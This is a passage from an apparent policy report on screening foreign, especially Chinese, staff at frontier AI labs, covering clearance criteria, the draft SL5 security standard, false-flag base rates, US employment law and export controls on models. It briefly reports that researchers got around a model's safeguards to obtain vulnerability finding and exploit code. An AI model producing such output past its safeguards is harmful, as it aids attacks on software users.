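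An applicant can raise one of the two concerns without the other. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, administrative judge Foreman (2026) found nothing disqualifying under foreign preference but ruled that the applicant had not overcome the concerns about foreign influence. Applicants can also overcome both, as in a Department of Defense (2019) decision in which an applicant received a clearance after officials had raised foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities.

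None of the 13 guidelines covers whether a foreign law requires the applicant to help that country's intelligence services. The guideline on foreign influence comes closest to the Pentagon's argument about Anthropic, but it covers the pressure that officials in Chengdu could apply through the engineer's parents.

A lab could use these questions for its most sensitive jobs, as Just Security suggests. It should be more careful about adopting the rule that doubt counts against the applicant. That rule is reasonable for 30 people who can copy the weights, but applying it to 3,000 people would exclude many good engineers, since most people with family abroad can't prove that nobody will ever threaten them.

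### The SL5 proposal

The most detailed vetting proposal for AI labs is in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from the research institute RAND. That level assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

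Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, though this doesn't mean that either company has adopted the draft. It assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels:

| Level | Checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Same form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
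| 4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, two-person approval |
| 5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but limited to sources a company can lawfully use. The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

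Only people at level 5 could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. A level 5 custodian would also have to take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

Besides vetting, the draft would physically limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's files filled two terabytes and the connection carried one megabit per second (both figures are assumptions), copying them out would take about six months. The limit works equally well against an engineer of any nationality and a hacker using a stolen password. It would do much less to protect a short description of a training method, which an engineer could memorise.

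Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and say that labs may need the government's help to do it well enough. They also list two unsolved problems that directly affect Chinese staff: how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether states such as California allow enough monitoring. An investigator can easily phone a former employer in Boston, but a call to one in Wuhan may be difficult to make and could alert the officials the lab is worried about.

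Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would cover personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings. This could give labs access to better checks than they can buy, but it would also give the government more influence over whom they hire.

### What AI companies do

AI companies publish more about how they guard their models than about how they vet staff. In 2024 OpenAI described an internal system in which more than one person must approve access to model weights, and the permission expires. The security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 also required two people to authorise access to weights and limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held them.

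Anthropic designed that standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. The standard didn't cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, including by compromising an insider. Its controls would still have hindered an engineer working for China's Ministry of State Security, but Anthropic didn't claim they would be enough to stop one.

Anthropic's public documents describe its vetting only in general terms. Under its privacy policy for staff, the company may be unable to employ people who withhold certain personal information, but the policy does not mention foreign contacts. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff, according to Constantin.

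The same reporting describes physical compartments at other companies. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly planted at OpenAI suggests such barriers can fail.

Companies are also hiring more counterintelligence staff to detect and stop spying by other states. Ma reports that Anthropic hired 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 so far in 2026. OpenAI's hires rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia has hired 16 so far in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

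These figures come from the workforce data company Revelio Labs and depend on how it classifies jobs. They show that the companies take spying more seriously than they did two years ago, but not how many spies the new staff have caught. Anthropic as a whole has also grown quickly in that time.

American agencies are also involved. In December 2026 the National Security Agency said it was working with AI labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In that statement, the agency didn't say whether it helps vet employees, although a presidential memorandum from June, NSPM-11, lists vetting as one form of help. In July, former officials told Congress that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology, Defense One reported.

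### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people, because thieves are rare. The assumed lab has 3,000 technical staff, 600 of them Chinese nationals, and 0.54 expected thieves. If it screens everyone with a check that catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other people, it would flag about 150 innocent people and catch an average of about 0.43 thieves.

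The lab can expect to flag 0.54 × 0.8 = 0.43 thieves and about 3,000 × 0.05 = 150 innocent people, so about 1 in 350 of the people flagged would be a thief. The check would also miss an expected 0.11 thieves, so a clean result doesn't prove that someone is safe.

| Who the lab screens | Expected thieves | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
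| All 3,000 staff | 0.54 | 0.43 | 150 | 1 in 350 |
| The 600 Chinese nationals | 0.30 | 0.24 | 30 | 1 in 130 |
| 100 people with the most sensitive access, at average risk | 0.018 | 0.014 | 5 | 1 in 350 |
| The same 100, at ten times the average risk | 0.18 | 0.14 | 5 | 1 in 36 |

Checking only the 100 people with the most sensitive access cuts the false flags to about five. Because the smaller group also contains fewer thieves, each flag is no more reliable unless these people are more likely to steal than other employees. They may well be, since a foreign service has more reason to approach someone who can copy the weights. Even if they aren't, a theft by one of them would do far more damage, and the lab can investigate five cases carefully.

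Screening only Chinese nationals makes each flag more likely to be correct than screening everyone does, because the example assumes that Chinese nationals are five times as likely to steal. But 129 of every 130 flags are still wrong. This approach also misses an expected 0.30 thieves, nearly three times as many as screening everyone, because nobody checks the other 2,400 people.

The false flags probably won't be spread evenly across staff. If the check depends heavily on relatives and travel, most of the people wrongly flagged will have family in China. In the extreme case where all 150 were Chinese nationals, a quarter of the lab's Chinese staff would be under suspicion.

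A flag is therefore a reason to check again, not to dismiss someone. A second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would reduce the false flags from 150 to about eight, and 1 in 23 of the remaining flags would be correct. But real checks often make the same mistakes. For example, the person who reads the questionnaire and the interviewer may both worry about an engineer whose parents live in Chengdu.

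Repeating the checks also increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If the lab screened everyone once a year and the mistakes were random each time, it would wrongly flag about 680 people at least once in five years. If it removed people's access after every flag, it would soon run short of engineers.

All these rates are assumptions, and real checks may be much worse. In a 2003 review of polygraphs, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included 10 spies. It calculated that a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 16 per cent of the innocent employees, or about 1,600 people. At the AI lab, that error rate would produce 480 false flags, and only about 1 flag in 1,100 would be correct.

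### What the law allows

American employers may ask about security risks, but federal law restricts what they can do about nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, which means the country that a person or their ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers a citizenship rule only if the rule has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A lab that hired Germans and Indians but refused Chinese citizens would find it hard to argue that its rule was unrelated to national origin.

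The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bans citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing, but it protects only American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. A Chinese engineer on a work visa therefore can't rely on it, but may still have a claim under Title VII or Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights law that courts have applied to employers that turn away non-citizens.

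Both modern laws have security exceptions, but the government generally has to impose the requirement. Title VII lets an employer refuse someone who doesn't meet a national security requirement that a federal statute or executive order imposes on the job. The immigration law allows citizenship discrimination where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

A job on Claude Gov that requires a Top Secret clearance would fit these exceptions. An ordinary research job at Anthropic probably wouldn't, no matter how worried the company was about Article 7. A lab that decided on its own to stop hiring Chinese citizens would be taking a serious legal risk.

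Even routine checks can lead to legal claims. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport, as part of a process that combined export checks with checks on the right to work.

It is safer to ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about relatives, travel and money. But if a lab excludes people born in China much more often than others because of their answers, an employee could still challenge the screening, and the lab might have to show that the questions were necessary for the job. That is easier to show for someone who handles model weights than for a recruiter. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

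Companies also have fewer tools than the government. A 1988 law bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports from outside investigators. An employer that orders one must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy.

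Lyons objects that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy who read one could learn what investigators had noticed, what they had missed and who had talked to them. Lyons wants Congress to override the state law so that technology companies can check employees for foreign influence. Lyons also wants Congress to require counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

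The concern is reasonable, but Lyons goes too far in saying the law effectively prevents these checks. A lab can still run them if it tells the applicant. The notice rules have an exception for suspected misconduct, so a lab needn't warn an employee it is already investigating for that reason.

Overriding California's law wouldn't be enough to keep the reports secret, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to give applicants a copy of an outside background report before rejecting them based on it.

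The right to see the report also protects the company from its own mistakes. Many people in China share the same few surnames, and different Chinese names can look identical in English spelling. An investigator could easily attribute one Zhang Wei's military research to a job applicant with the same name. With so many false flags, some reports will contain errors, and the applicant may be the only person who can spot them.

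Just Security suggests a narrower override, limited to defined sensitive roles. It also suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give labs only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources, but an engineer who lost a job because of a secret recommendation would have no way to challenge it. People who are refused a security clearance can generally learn the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and appeal. Engineers at private labs would need similar rights.

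### Whether screening works

Nobody has published a comparison of theft at AI labs that vet staff closely and at labs that don't. Most of the available evidence comes from failures, which can show how people get through but not how often. Screening may also deter spies from applying, and those successes are never recorded. Two specialists, Martin and Mercer (2025), write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the risks from human insiders are already "hard enough to understand and manage".

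Some screening failures have been severe. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, passed one in 1994. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, two years after the executive order on insider threats. All three were American citizens, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped any of them.

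Ames's case is also evidence that some of the questions are useful. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a government salary, and SEAD-4 tells officials to look for that kind of unexplained wealth. The CIA had heard about his spending years before his arrest in 1994 but was slow to investigate it.

Controls after hiring can catch what vetting misses, as a 2024 case shows. KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff in cybersecurity, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4's security software detected malware being loaded onto the new laptop, and the company cut off the laptop's access the same day. A rule against foreign staff would not have prevented the hire, because the stolen identity was American.

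Ding and Alfozan were hired by companies with plenty of money for background checks. Network records exposed most of Ding's uploads, and security cameras helped to identify Alfozan as a suspect. Known cases make monitoring look more effective than vetting, because anyone stopped by vetting never became an insider. Still, there may not yet have been anything for vetting to find when Ding and Alfozan were hired.

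This evidence supports putting most of the effort into limiting access and reviewing how people use it, and reserving deep vetting for the few people who could do the most harm. Vetting those few makes sense even with a high error rate, because a company can properly follow up on five flags but not 150.

Companies also depend on employees to report approaches by foreign intelligence, and heavy-handed screening can discourage them from doing so. An engineer whose parents in Chengdu just had a visit from an intelligence officer has reason to stay quiet if reporting it means losing access, a job and perhaps a visa. SEAD-4 addresses this by counting a prompt report in the person's favour. Lyons, who says Chinese nationals are often the first victims of Beijing's system, would go further and offer protection instead of prosecution to researchers who report being pressured. A lab can't promise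 immunity or a visa, but it can promise not to fire anyone just for making an honest report.

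## Export controls on access by foreign persons

A private lab can mostly choose how closely to vet its staff, but it has to obey the export rules. If it shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco without a licence, it can face civil and criminal penalties. The rules depend on what the engineer sees and on the engineer's immigration status, while the intelligence-law argument is about what Beijing might demand.

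### How a safety test can become an export

Suppose a Chinese engineer on a work visa tests a lab's models before release. One test checks whether a new model could help someone make chemical weapons, so the engineer asks it technical questions and reads the answers.

The deemed export rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats any release of "technology" or source code to this engineer as an export to China.

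"Technology" here means only the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a particular item. If the model repeats a chemistry textbook, the engineer can read the answer freely because the information is already public. But if the model works out an unpublished production step for a chemical on the control list, and sending that step to China would require a licence, the lab has made a deemed export as soon as the engineer reads the answer.

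AI makes export controls on access by foreign persons harder to follow. A chipmaker can classify a blueprint before anyone opens it, but when a lab tests whether a model will write a certain answer, there is nothing to classify until the model writes it.

### The model, its weights and its answers

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, and Schnabel point out in Just Security that a model's answer can contain controlled technology even if the model itself isn't controlled. Before June 2026, answers were the main problem for a lab because the government wasn't enforcing any control on the models themselves.

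In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that covered the weights of the largest closed AI models. The law firm King & Spalding says the rule left out open-weight models and any model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That May, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

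Typing questions into a model was even less likely to count as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still relied on those opinions in 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June departed from all this for two models:

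| What the engineer gets | Before the letter | Under the letter, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Not an export in itself | Licence needed |
| Model weights | No enforced control specific to weights | Licence needed |
| An answer containing controlled technology | Deemed export, with a licence needed if the same export to China would need one | Same |

### Applying for a licence

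The lab, not the engineer, applies for the licence. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on without authorisation. They can approve the application on condition that the lab takes certain precautions.

While the licence application is pending, the lab has to keep the engineer away from the controlled work. The engineer can still do other jobs, but someone hired to run weapons tests may have little to do. Exceptions let employers give nationals of partner countries access to some technologies without a licence. Khawam and Schnabel note that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

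The federal form for many work visas requires employers to certify, before the engineer arrives, whether they will need an export licence to share technology with the worker. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the research organisation New Mexico Consortium, covers this step. An AI lab's answer is partly a guess if it is hiring someone to test a model it hasn't trained yet.

### The letter of 12 June

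On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

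After the government learned of the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June that it would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered foreign persons on Anthropic's staff in California.

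Commerce often notifies a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has used these letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military*. This seems similar to the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic's employees, but the order also covered a Canadian customer and a German engineer. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the government had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

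Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and turned off both models for all customers that night, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), confirmed that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company said it would comply but argued that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users.

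Other labs had reason to worry. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that if the directive became general policy, developing frontier models might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether their developers would receive similar letters. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers.

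### How the controls ended

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the terms.

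On 30 June he withdrew the rest. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models, and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

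The fixes Anthropic described all concerned its models and their users, and it announced no new checks on its staff. As Axios quotes it, the 26 June exemption covered all of the company's foreign employees, including Chinese citizens, although Lutnick could have kept the licence requirement for them alone. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had told a court that those employees made Anthropic more dangerous.

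This is fairly good evidence that the Commerce Department didn't consider Anthropic's Chinese staff the main problem. It isn't conclusive, because the company may have given officials private assurances about its employees, and the department never published a full explanation of why it imposed or lifted the controls.

### A reported ban and an offer of help

Before the June letter, administration officials floated a plan to bar foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel describe. Companies objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June did not include the plan. The phrase "foreign employees" leaves it unclear whether the ban would have covered green-card holders.

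Three days later, Trump took a very different approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help.

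The offer could matter a great deal for Chinese staff, because the agencies hold intelligence files that no lab can search. But the wording doesn't oblige any agency to vet anyone, or any company to accept help. It also doesn't mention nationality, so an agency could also help a lab check an American with unexplained money.

Since July, the government has mostly tried to control which organisations can use American AI and chips:

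- In July, the administration began deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.
- On 13 August, a member of the House introduced a bill to keep certain foreign nationals out of the National Laboratories, the federal government's research centres. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.
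- On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports.

None of these measures restricts whom a private AI company may employ. A bill that has passed the House could matter more, because it would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress doesn't think the bureau already has that power, although the June letter was based on the assumption that it did. If the bill becomes law, a future letter like the one to Anthropic would be harder to challenge in court.

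### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign staff around controlled technology for decades. They usually use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what safeguards. The US Bureau of Industry and Security looks for commitment from management, physical and computer security, staff screening, training, and checks on whether the plan works.

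A plan for the engineer running weapons tests might put those tests on a separate system, with accounts only for people who can lawfully see any answer the model might produce. The engineer could still run the ordinary tests. Colleagues would learn not to paste the answers into a shared chat or describe them over lunch, because telling the engineer about controlled technology is also a release.

Khawam and Schnabel think every frontier lab with foreign staff near controlled information should have such a plan. Its main advantage is that it keeps the problem small, since most employees never need to see controlled information. It is weaker against deliberate theft, because someone with permission to see an answer can still memorise it.

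### The "substantive contacts" test

Section 126.18 of ITAR, the State Department's rules on arms exports, takes people's ties and conduct into account. It covers foreign companies that lawfully receive American defence technology and employ people from other countries. A typical case is a British aerospace firm with an Indian engineer. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* refers to such employees in its title as "dual nationals or third-country nationals".

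The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) explains the policy. The firm must screen such employees, decide whether to give them access, and keep records. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls* describes two ways to meet the screening requirement. The firm can rely on a security clearance from its own government or check employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China.

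The second check covers much of what worries people about Chinese intelligence. It includes regular travel, business and personal contacts, homes and financial connections abroad, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees*. Learn Export Compliance's *State/DDTC Posts Implementation Considerations* adds family and contacts with officials or their proxies. Employees must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

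Under the regulation, as published on FindLaw, the State Department presumes that anyone with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries is a risk. The firm must keep its screening records for five years. DDTC, the State Department office that runs ITAR, calls the test "a discretionary standard" and lets firms write in for advice as a last resort.

If the engineer in the example phones their parents in Chengdu every Sunday, a firm could decide that the calls create no risk, because only contacts that might lead to a technology leak matter. It could also refuse access because an intelligence officer might use the parents. The test also considers nationality, since one of its factors is "continued citizenship or allegiance".

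The exemption in section 126.18 is for foreign recipients of American technology, so an American lab can't use it for its own engineer in California. Khawam and Schnabel offer it as a template for labs. If an AI model's answer contains technical data about a weapon, the lab needs a State Department licence to show that answer to a Chinese national. The department's policy is to deny those licences, so the engineer's contacts and conduct make little difference.

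Under the wording of section 126.18, a Chinese citizen at an approved British firm could in principle see American defence data after passing the contacts test, even though the same person at a lab in San Francisco would almost certainly be refused. Khawam and Schnabel expect labs to respond by keeping Chinese engineers out of tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

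### How well the rules fit the intelligence-law argument

The export rules, which were never meant to enforce a view about Article 7, do not cover Chinese citizens with green cards or, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, Chinese dissidents with asylum. They do cover a British researcher on a work visa. Unlike the June letter, however, the rules have exceptions for partner countries, which often help in such cases.

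The rules can also tie people to China even if Article 7 doesn't bind them as citizens. BIS generally uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so sharing technology with a British citizen who later became a permanent resident of China counts as an export to China. Under ITAR, past citizenships also count, so its policy of denial toward China can affect a Canadian who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago.

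Distinguishing employees by immigration status makes more sense if the worry is that they will go home. Someone on a temporary visa may have to leave the United States when the job ends, and can then take what they learned to a Chinese company without ever having been a spy. A green-card holder has settled and is less likely to leave. The Pentagon's argument, however, is about what employees might do for Chinese intelligence while they still work at the lab.

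The deemed export rule treats sharing controlled information with a Chinese engineer as sharing it with China, whether or not the engineer would ever pass it on. This is convenient for a licensing office, which can't predict what each person will do. But the Pentagon would have to prove that Chinese engineers do pass information on, and the rule is not evidence of this because it assumes it.

### Individual checks or a nationality rule

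Khawam and Schnabel want access to depend on a person's contacts and conduct wherever the law allows, with the closest checks on the few people who could do the most damage. They argue mainly that a general ban would send researchers to foreign competitors, above all China. They also want the government to publish clear rules, so that labs don't have to guess them from letters to individual companies.

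A group of Republican senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, argues that vetting Chinese nationals who work at the National Laboratories can't be enough, because Chinese law obliges every citizen to support intelligence operations and Beijing intimidates people overseas. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, according to New Kerala, an Indian news site.

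There is a serious argument for a nationality rule even if Article 7 has little force abroad. Vetting covers an engineer's circumstances only up to the day of the check. A Chinese intelligence officer can visit the engineer's parents the following week, and an honest engineer with a spotless record may then give in. A lab also can't easily verify what someone says about family or past jobs in China. A nationality rule avoids both problems and is simple to apply, since managers don't have to judge anyone's character.

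The senators' argument supports a rule based on Chinese citizenship, but the export category of "foreign person" isn't defined that way. The 3,200 figure leaves out permanent residents, though Article 7 covers them equally. To include them at private companies, Congress would probably need to pass a new law, since employers generally can't discriminate against green-card holders by citizenship unless the government requires it. Even that law would not cover a naturalised American with parents in Chengdu, though the point about intimidation applies equally to that person.

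The case for a nationality rule is therefore strongest for a few jobs where one theft would be disastrous and moving someone to other work would cause little disruption. Licensing is a compromise for those jobs, in which nationality determines who needs a license and officials with access to intelligence then assess each person. The lab in the earlier example, with 600 Chinese nationals of whom six could copy the weights, could manage six applications. If it had to apply for all 600, much of its technical staff would be waiting for permission to work.
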